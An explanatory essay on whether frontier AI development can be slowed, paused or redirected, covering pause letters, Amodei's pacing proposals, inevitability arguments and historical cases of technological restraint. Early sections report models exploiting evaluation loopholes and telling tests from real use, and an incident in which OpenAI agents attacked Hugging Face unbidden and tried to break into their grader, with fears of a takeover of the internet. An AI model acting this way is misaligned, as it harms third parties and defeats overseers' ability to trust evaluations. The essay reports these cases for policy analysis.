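# Whether AI Development Can Be Slowed or Redirected, and the Case for Public Safety Research Programmes

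## What slowing, stopping and redirecting AI would mean

Since the early 2020s a handful of companies have built ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and a growing number of researchers, public figures and company heads want them to slow down or build something different. Others argue that nobody can hold the technology back, or that anyone who tried would hand it to a rival. People also disagree about whether governments should fund research on making AI safe on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and some think the money would do more good in other technologies. People on every side use the main terms loosely, so this section begins by defining them.

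### Frontier AI and its inputs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies and training runs that produce them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and operating a computer. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi counted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon among the newest models.

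The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean a huge body of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the weights) when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code. Running the finished model to answer users or do work is called inference. Much of the worry about control arises because nobody writes the rules that produce the model's answers by hand at any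 stage.

AI capability grows with computing power (compute), algorithms, data, skilled people, and the money to pay for them. For about a decade, most of the gains came from larger training runs. More recently, post-training and extra compute at inference have contributed a growing share, because a model that works through intermediate steps before answering can solve harder problems. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, expecting more compute to keep producing gains.

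Each input also offers a way to slow or redirect AI development. Pretraining needs so many chips that restricting access to them would affect it first. But developers can partly substitute one input for another. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 this way. That figure excludes pretraining, so it is far below the full cost of a frontier model, but it suggests that developers could partly get around a limit on one input.

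### Why some people want more time

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. The unchecked case is the hard part, because training rewards outputs that score well, and a system can score well either by doing what people want or by picking up on what the test measures. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a system will behave in real use.

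The worry grows as AI becomes more capable. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work, and a misaligned superintelligence might pursue the wrong goal with more skill than the people trying to stop it. Nobody knows when, or whether, such a system will arrive. In November, Zvi thought superintelligent AI researchers were possible within a year if trends continued, but added that this might not happen.

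The dates are so uncertain partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human input. Suppose, for illustration, that building the next generation takes a year and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, then never exceeds two years, no matter how many generations are built. If chips, electricity or slow experiments limit the pace instead, AI systems that do research speed up progress somewhat, but there is no runaway acceleration. Bengio and colleagues treat both outcomes as plausible before 2030, along with a plateau.

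In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the loop has started to operate across the industry, and that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. He is also alarmed by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He does not explain how he arrived at that timeframe.

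Extra time would go mostly to alignment research. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. Governments also need time. In June, Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly.

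Whether a year or two is enough is disputed. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects that getting the risk very low will take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that a slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Amodei also thinks the lead is short. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That lead does not cover "a year or two" unless China slows too or export controls on chips widen the gap. Amodei wants both talks with China and export controls.

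Slowing AI could also delay cures for diseases, and each year of delay would mean more deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

### The public debate since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. The request was narrower than many people think. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not call for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on sale.

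The laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to, because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute's press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), listed as political effects a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all followed the letter, but legislators would probably have taken an interest anyway, because ChatGPT had reached the public a few months earlier.

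The institute's next large appeal, on 22 October 2025, called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon as signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the signatures at over 50,000. The institute also released a poll of Americans. Tegmark claimed that 95% of them do not want a race to superintelligence, which stretches the result. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and the 95% is apparently everyone else, whatever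 their view. The 64% who wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable are a better measure of support for the statement. They are a clear majority, but the institute that released the poll is a campaigning organisation.

In September 2026 Amodei published a call for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk publicly agreed. AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. On 30 November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of safeguards before each further step. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed this because they think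 even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back some of their own training.

Dave Karpf (2026) did not welcome the conversion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that such companies should police themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, since a front-runner can gain from a slower race, but it concerns who should set the pace and doesn't settle whether the pace is too fast.

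### Stopping, pausing, slowing and redirecting

These appeals ask for different things, and a good argument against one is often no argument against another.

Stopping AI development means ending the work with no date for resuming it. Pausing means halting the training or improvement of the most capable models for a time, as the 2023 letter asked. Slowing, or pacing, means that work continues but a given level of capability arrives later than it otherwise would. Amodei explicitly favours slowing. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Redirecting means changing the kind of technology being developed, and need not change the speed. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, wants rapid development of AI tools that help cure diseases, but no autonomous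 machines smarter than people.

The 2025 statement is hard to place in a single category. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary safety requirement. Which of them is right depends on whether the two conditions for lifting the prohibition are ever met. If scientists and the public were satisfied after five years, it would have been a long pause, but if they never were, it would be a stop. The prohibition would neither pause nor stop work on AI short of superintelligence, and the institute promoted the statement as a way to redirect effort toward controllable tools for health, energy and education.

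Pausing and slowing overlap too. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, yet Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, pausing one stage of its work in order to go slower. Lifland wants companies to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. If the talks fail and China races ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

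A six-month pause in training may also delay AI development by less than six months. During the pause, manufacturers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and developers can use both as soon as the restriction ends. This unused potential is called overhang. The delay is between zero and the full length of the pause, depending on what else stops.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which activity slows. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research will probably not slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help prevent misuse by customers but would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were under evaluation inside OpenAI, not in use by customers.

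### Three claims inside "inevitable"

"AI is inevitable" can mean that somebody will build very powerful AI eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that nobody can change what form it takes. Speakers move from the first claim to the other two, usually without noticing, but the first supports neither.

Slowing AI development could delay a capability by years, even if it doesn't prevent it. Suppose that some worrying level of capability needs 100 times the effective compute behind today's best models, where "effective" counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is log(100) / log(g). That is 3.3 years if g = 4, 6.6 years if g = 2, and about 17.6 years if g = 1.3. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real threshold, but the system arrives in all three cases, with more than 14 years between the earliest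 and latest dates. The growth rate depends on money, chips and people, all of which governments and investors can influence.

People can also influence the form the technology takes. As Amodei argues, whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and test, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and how well they can inspect it. On the opposite view, he says, developing AI would be like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Karpf, who trusts Amodei very little, agrees that the technology can be shaped. He thinks emerging technologies develop toward whatever makes money, and that regulation changes which uses make money. So even if powerful AI came in two years, people would still have some choice about its form.

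Amodei combines the three claims in this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI inevitable and, a few paragraphs later, called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. By the autumn he was asking for powerful AI to arrive later and in a safer form. He could be wrong about any of these points, but they don't contradict each other.

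An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. That may well be true, but the United States and the Soviet Union did sign those treaties.

If g is 1 in the calculation, effective compute stops growing and the system never arrives. Even the claim that it will arrive "eventually" therefore depends on a prediction that somebody, somewhere, will always have the means and motive to keep adding to the inputs.

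## Arguments that AI development is inevitable

Four arguments support the prediction that somebody will always continue AI development. They draw on the history of invention, a conjecture about where research leads if it never stops, competition between societies, and the money at stake. Each gives some reason to expect powerful AI, but they differ considerably in what they imply about when it will arrive and what it will look like.

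### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each worked out. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that an invention combines things a culture already has, so a society with boats and steam engines will get steamboats whoever builds the first one. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that multiple discovery was the norm, partly because scientists often drop their work when they hear that a rival has beaten them, so these cases go uncounted. The psychologist Dean Simonton later merged Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue with several others and, as the technology writer Kelly (2010) reports, mapped 1,546 cases.

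Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, applies this history to AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on the company's website, argue roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so discoveries come in a largely fixed order.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the discovery, and often several people do.
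3. People cannot forgo a technology that gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.
4. AI that does whole jobs without a person gives such an advantage.
5. Therefore people will build it, and anyone who declines just leaves it to others.

Some proponents of inevitability argue that an invention follows quickly once it becomes possible. They cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on different continents, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Finally, they argue that isolated societies converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he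 found irrigated farming, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, much as in Spain.

All this is fairly good evidence about what people invent. But a list of discoveries can't include those that people could have made and didn't, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how many there were. Suppose many people try independently, and each discovery within reach has on average μ successful discoverers in a given period. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution. A share e^(−μ) of the discoveries has no discoverer at all, μ²e^(−μ)/2 has two, and μ³e^(−μ)/6 has three, so the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3. Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. That makes μ about 0.85 and e^(−μ) about 43%. A world with plenty of multiple discoveries could therefore still miss two-fifths of what was within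 its reach in any one period. (The historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's data with the same distribution in 1963, using an average of one discoverer, which gives 37%.)

In the model, all discoveries are equally attractive, but AI attracts far more effort than most. If an advance would have five successful discoverers on average, the chance that nobody makes it is below 1%. That figure is correct only if attempts succeed or fail independently, but a law, a treaty or a shortage of chips would affect every laboratory at once.

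The evidence for inevitability is weaker on the timing of inventions. Only about a fifth of the multiple discoveries Merton studied fell within a year of each other, and about a third were ten or more years apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biology went 34 years without using them, until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The Aztec case shows a larger gap in timing. Cortés brought steel, guns and ocean-going ships, the Aztecs had none of them, and the difference helped decide who conquered whom.

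The form an invention takes also varies. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. GPT-4 is a single case, and its main prerequisite, compute, did not become available automatically. Barnett and colleagues infer the available compute from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which reflects what customers chose to spend.

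Nuclear power and human cloning seem to contradict the claim that people cannot forgo a technology with a big enough advantage. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power has substitutes such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. Both replies are reasonable, but together they leave few cases that could count against the claim, because its defenders can nearly always say that a technology people have held back had a substitute or needed more time to provide an advantage.

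They concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change when it happens. Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism*, rejecting total determinism and arguing that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic and agrees that how a society produces things does much to determine what it is like. But Keller objects that the essay argues at length that automation will come and gives almost no argument that the result will be good.

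### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to his technological completion conjecture, if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This implies that people will eventually develop superintelligence, provided that it is possible, that it counts as an important basic capability, and that research continues.

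Bostrom thought the added premises, continued technological development and the feasibility of superintelligence, were both likely but not guaranteed, as Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts. His conjecture is also weaker than Mechanize's claim. Barnett and his co-authors expect roughly the same technologies to arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, while Bostrom makes a claim only about which technologies will eventually exist.

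He reasons that a neglected capability gets easier to reach as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds. That is a serious problem for a permanent ban. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous AI system costs $1 billion to build today and that inspectors catch every project costing more than $1 million. If the cost halves each year, the ban works for about ten years, since ten halvings divide the cost by roughly a thousand. If it halves every three years, the ban works for about thirty. A ban would therefore last longer if it also reduced the number of people looking for cheaper methods, because the cost would fall more slowly.

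Bostrom's escape clause covers only a halt to research in general, so a ban on one kind of AI would not trigger it. A collapse of civilisation would, and so might a world government that ended all research. Anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence forever while the rest of science continues must therefore reject the conjecture, which they can do because it is unproven. Waiting cannot refute it, because if superintelligence has not arrived by 2200, a believer can still say that it will come later.

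The claim that people will eventually develop a technology is consistent with any length of delay, so it is little help to someone deciding what to do in the next ten years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom himself considered the objection that restricting a technology is futile if people will develop it anyway. He answered that it still matters when they develop it, who does so and in what circumstances.

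### Selection by military and economic competition

Multiple discovery explains how inventions appear, but not why societies end up using technologies they dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, societies with more effective tools and institutions win wars, grow richer and attract imitators, and the others must copy them or decline. Over time, the surviving societies come to share the traits that competition rewards, even if none of them wanted that outcome.

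Dafoe's argument implies that societies will adopt AI if it brings a large military or economic advantage and they continue to compete with each other. This is a better argument than the idea that technology develops by its own inner logic, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, identifies as the strong form of technological determinism. In Dafoe's account, people make all the decisions, but some decisions leave them at a disadvantage to their competitors.

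Dafoe also set conditions on when this holds, the most important of which is scale. Selection can override what people prefer over centuries and across many societies, but over a few years and inside particular organisations, their choices, customs and politics have much more influence. The decisions now before governments concern a few years, two leading countries and a handful of companies, so Dafoe's own argument leaves a lot of room for choice.

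An advocate of inevitability can answer that AI will speed up selection itself. Barnett and colleagues expect a country that refuses advanced AI to fall far behind quickly. That depends on how large the advantage is and how long the country waits. If AI raised the adopters' growth to 10% a year while an abstaining economy grew by 2%, the adopters' size relative to it would rise by 16% in two years and more than double in ten. On these made-up numbers, a two-year delay looks tolerable but permanent refusal looks ruinous. Military advantage may build up less smoothly, since a lead of a few months could be decisive if it let one side disable the other's weapons.

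Competition also favours technologies that help their users, and AI that its developer cannot control may not help them. Competition would eliminate such AI if the harm were visible early and small enough to survive, but it gives no protection against a failure that nobody recovers from.

According to Jedlička, the historian Alex Roland holds that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe's mechanism adds pressure from others to go through. Jedlička objects that forecasts of AI often include this pressure but leave out resistance, such as protest movements and political conflict, which can change a technology's path before it spreads. The objection is fair, though resistance in one country does not remove the pressure from another.

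### Commercial reward and the spread of know-how

A more practical argument is that a company achieves nothing by stopping, because AI makes money and too many other people know how to build it. Its competitors would have both the incentive and the skill to carry on. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told US senators in 2023 that the genie was out of the bottle. He said that researchers had published the algorithms and that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button.

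The financial incentive to develop AI is large, and the money pays for better models, which then speed up the development of the next ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

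Investors reward what they expect to be profitable, which is not always speed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that he would delay the next model. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves very little, and other news may have moved the price. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that markets will immediately punish any company that slows down.

Dally's point about software is correct for existing models and published methods. But the next frontier model also needs many chips, which nobody can send electronically. Companies that are behind partly depend on the leaders, because they train on the leaders' model outputs or learn from their papers which methods work. If the leader stops, these companies may slow down too, though nobody knows by how much. The current gap between companies is therefore only a rough guide to how soon a competitor would replace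 a company that left.

### Whether belief in inevitability helps to produce it

Several writers think the belief that AI development is inevitable is a self-fulfilling prophecy. That idea comes from Merton, who also thought most discoveries would be made independently by several people. In the standard example, depositors who think a sound bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, which makes it fail.

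In a history of ideas, Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and separate those who are certain of this from those who think it likely. They argue that certainty about AI's future requires confidence that machines can be intelligent, that long-run patterns in history will persist, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. None of these is a purely technical question. Predictions from fitted curves have been both too high and too low. Around 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to approach infinite speed by 2025, and in 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States.

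Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They reason that a company or government that thinks AGI is coming anyway sees little harm in building it and much to gain from being first. So it invests, its rivals do the same, and AGI arrives sooner.

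This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, because people invest when they see the models improve and the revenue grow. The bank example is also limited, since belief alone can ruin a bank but cannot make an impossible machine work. Belief can still bring forward a machine that is possible, and discourage people from trying to restrain it.

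In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looks for the discouraging effect in the US Senate. The study covers six hearings on AI oversight that the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. To find which shared understandings of AI came up, Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped the passages into themes.

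Speakers often presented AI as enormously beneficial, inevitable, and tied to American values and competition with foreign rivals. Senator Cory Booker used the same genie metaphor as Dally. Sam Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that Altman left out the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush without rules.

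The quotations show that senators and company representatives spoke in similar terms, but not that the senators got the idea from the companies or that it stopped them from legislating. Leach gives examples without counting how often each theme appeared, and apparently did the coding alone. In the text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but the appendix lists 21 people, with eight labelled simply as tech industry and several more in mixed or former roles. Blumenthal's remark may have been only a political forecast, and in 2023 it was correct. The opposite view was also represented, since two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed that year's letter asking for a pause.

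Other research finds similar language outside the Senate. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such language locks governments in, because governments then need returns on their investments and have to fulfil their promises.

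Oldenburg and Papyshev add that people who fear AI, people who celebrate it and people who criticise its present harms all tend to treat its course as predetermined, which narrows the policies they consider. The texts they analyse, from three organisations and individuals, only partly support this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, wants an international halt or strict controls, so it does not think governments are powerless. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised people, thinks communities can refuse harmful systems.

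### Amodei's middle position and the case for a ban

Amodei accepts part of the argument from competition but rejects its fatalism. In November 2026 he gave three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He does, however, consider slowing down both possible and necessary.

Only the worry about authoritarian states bears on whether stopping is feasible. The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want to stop. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development was impossible, so he evidently thinks a single company can stop. He must therefore mean that getting everyone to stop is infeasible.

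But a country that slows down also gives up its lead. Suppose it is L months ahead of a rival that continues at full speed, and it cuts its own pace to a fraction s of the rival's. The rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. A country with a nine-month lead loses it in nine months if it stops completely, or in 27 months if it continues at two-thirds of the rival's pace. In those 27 months it does 18 months' worth of work, so it has delayed its own progress by nine months, the same as if it had stopped.

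Before the rival catches up, slowing can therefore produce no more total delay than stopping. But it spreads the delay over a longer period, in which developers can study newer models, keep earning money and change course. An agreement with the rival would allow more delay in either case. A slowdown requires less of each side and may be easier to negotiate, but a complete halt to large training runs would probably be easier to check.

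Those who want a ban think the slowdown Amodei calls for is too weak. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders argues that slowing down is not enough, comparing it to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

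The image is persuasive if the current road does lead to a cliff. Amodei thinks careful developers can steer around it, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think no one can, because scientists have no reliable way to determine what dangers a future model will pose. They expect that approving models one at a time would give companies a stamp of safety while the risky work continues. Amodei has also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, but Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically.

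These objections to relying on a slowdown for safety are strong, but they are weaker evidence that a ban is feasible, because an American law would not by itself bind China. Supporters of a ban need either an international agreement or enough American control over chips and other inputs to hold back everyone else. Amodei also needs one of these if he wants more time than the American lead provides.

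### What the arguments imply about timing

None of these arguments establishes a timeline. The completion conjecture concerns what happens eventually, so it is consistent with a delay of a century. Multiple discovery suggests a wait of years or decades once every prerequisite exists, but for AI the prerequisites include data centres that somebody has to pay for. Selection can force the pace of development over a few years only if a small lead brings a very large advantage, and the size of that advantage is a guess.

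The spread of know-how is the tightest limit on how long a slowdown could last. Amodei estimates in WPXI that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only the leader stopped, another company would probably reach the same point within months. If all the American companies stopped, Chinese developers would take about 6 to 12 months to catch up at their present pace, or longer if they depend on American advances. A slowdown that also included the Chinese developers could last as long as the agreement held and nobody else could afford to catch up.

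## Technologies that were delayed, limited or abandoned

The historical case against technological inevitability rests on technologies that people could have developed, or developed sooner, but chose not to. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it too quickly, partly because they thought restraint would be radical. She listed technologies that, by her guess, were economically valuable but advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

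Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was holding penicillin back, so the eleven-year delay shows that people can neglect even a hugely valuable technology.

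AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, later examined a few cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without challenge trials for COVID-19 led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Its explanation is that ethics boards are blamed if a trial they approve goes wrong, but not for deaths caused by delay.

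These sums were mostly not available to the people making the decisions. Pfizer could not have captured the social value of an earlier vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason for doubt, since the actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

### Missing cases and false ones

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a planned bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks even this is an undercount, because technologies that are never deployed leave few traces and are easily forgotten. People who do come across an abandoned plan tend to assume that it would never have worked.

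Gaps in the record of abandoned technologies could make restraint look much rarer than it was. Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and deliberately gave up 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the 40, restraint will seem to have happened in 14% of cases (10 out of 70) instead of 40%.

But historians can also mistake failure for restraint. If they added 20 projects that had simply failed, the apparent rate of restraint would rise to 33% (30 out of 90). Several items on Maas's list look doubtful for this reason. Nuclear aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and conflicts of interest among officials helped to end the French hovertrain. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", but it moved the money to more practical computing, which gives little reason to think it feared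 such machines. Secrecy can also inflate the rate, because historians may count a hidden weapons programme as restraint until somebody exposes it.

Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate. His broader list is still evidence against the claim that every feasible technology arrives on schedule, since a budget dispute can delay a technology as effectively as a moral objection. It is much weaker evidence that societies can refuse a technology because it is dangerous. Cases where people knew what they were giving up are better evidence of that.

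### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. A colleague worried that bacteria carrying the virus's tumour genes might infect laboratory workers, and Berg put off further experiments. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut.

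On 26 July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing this episode with later debates on gene editing, describes both types. One added genes for new toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying DNA, and the other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, despite some loud objections, that the work should resume under strict rules.

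The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976, which matched precautions to the risk of each experiment. The most dangerous work needed airlocks and showers, and some experiments required a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Legislators passed none of the laws they proposed, but the NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research.

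The moratorium lasted about seven months and seems to have done little harm. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned in 1973 that precautions would mean fewer grants and a longer wait for control of cancer. The dangers of the experiments also turned out to be small. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of them, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, because nobody could have been sure of the outcome in 1974. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to use recombinant DNA, not give it up, and the pause helped them do so with the public's trust.

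### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, no company started building a US reactor that it later finished.

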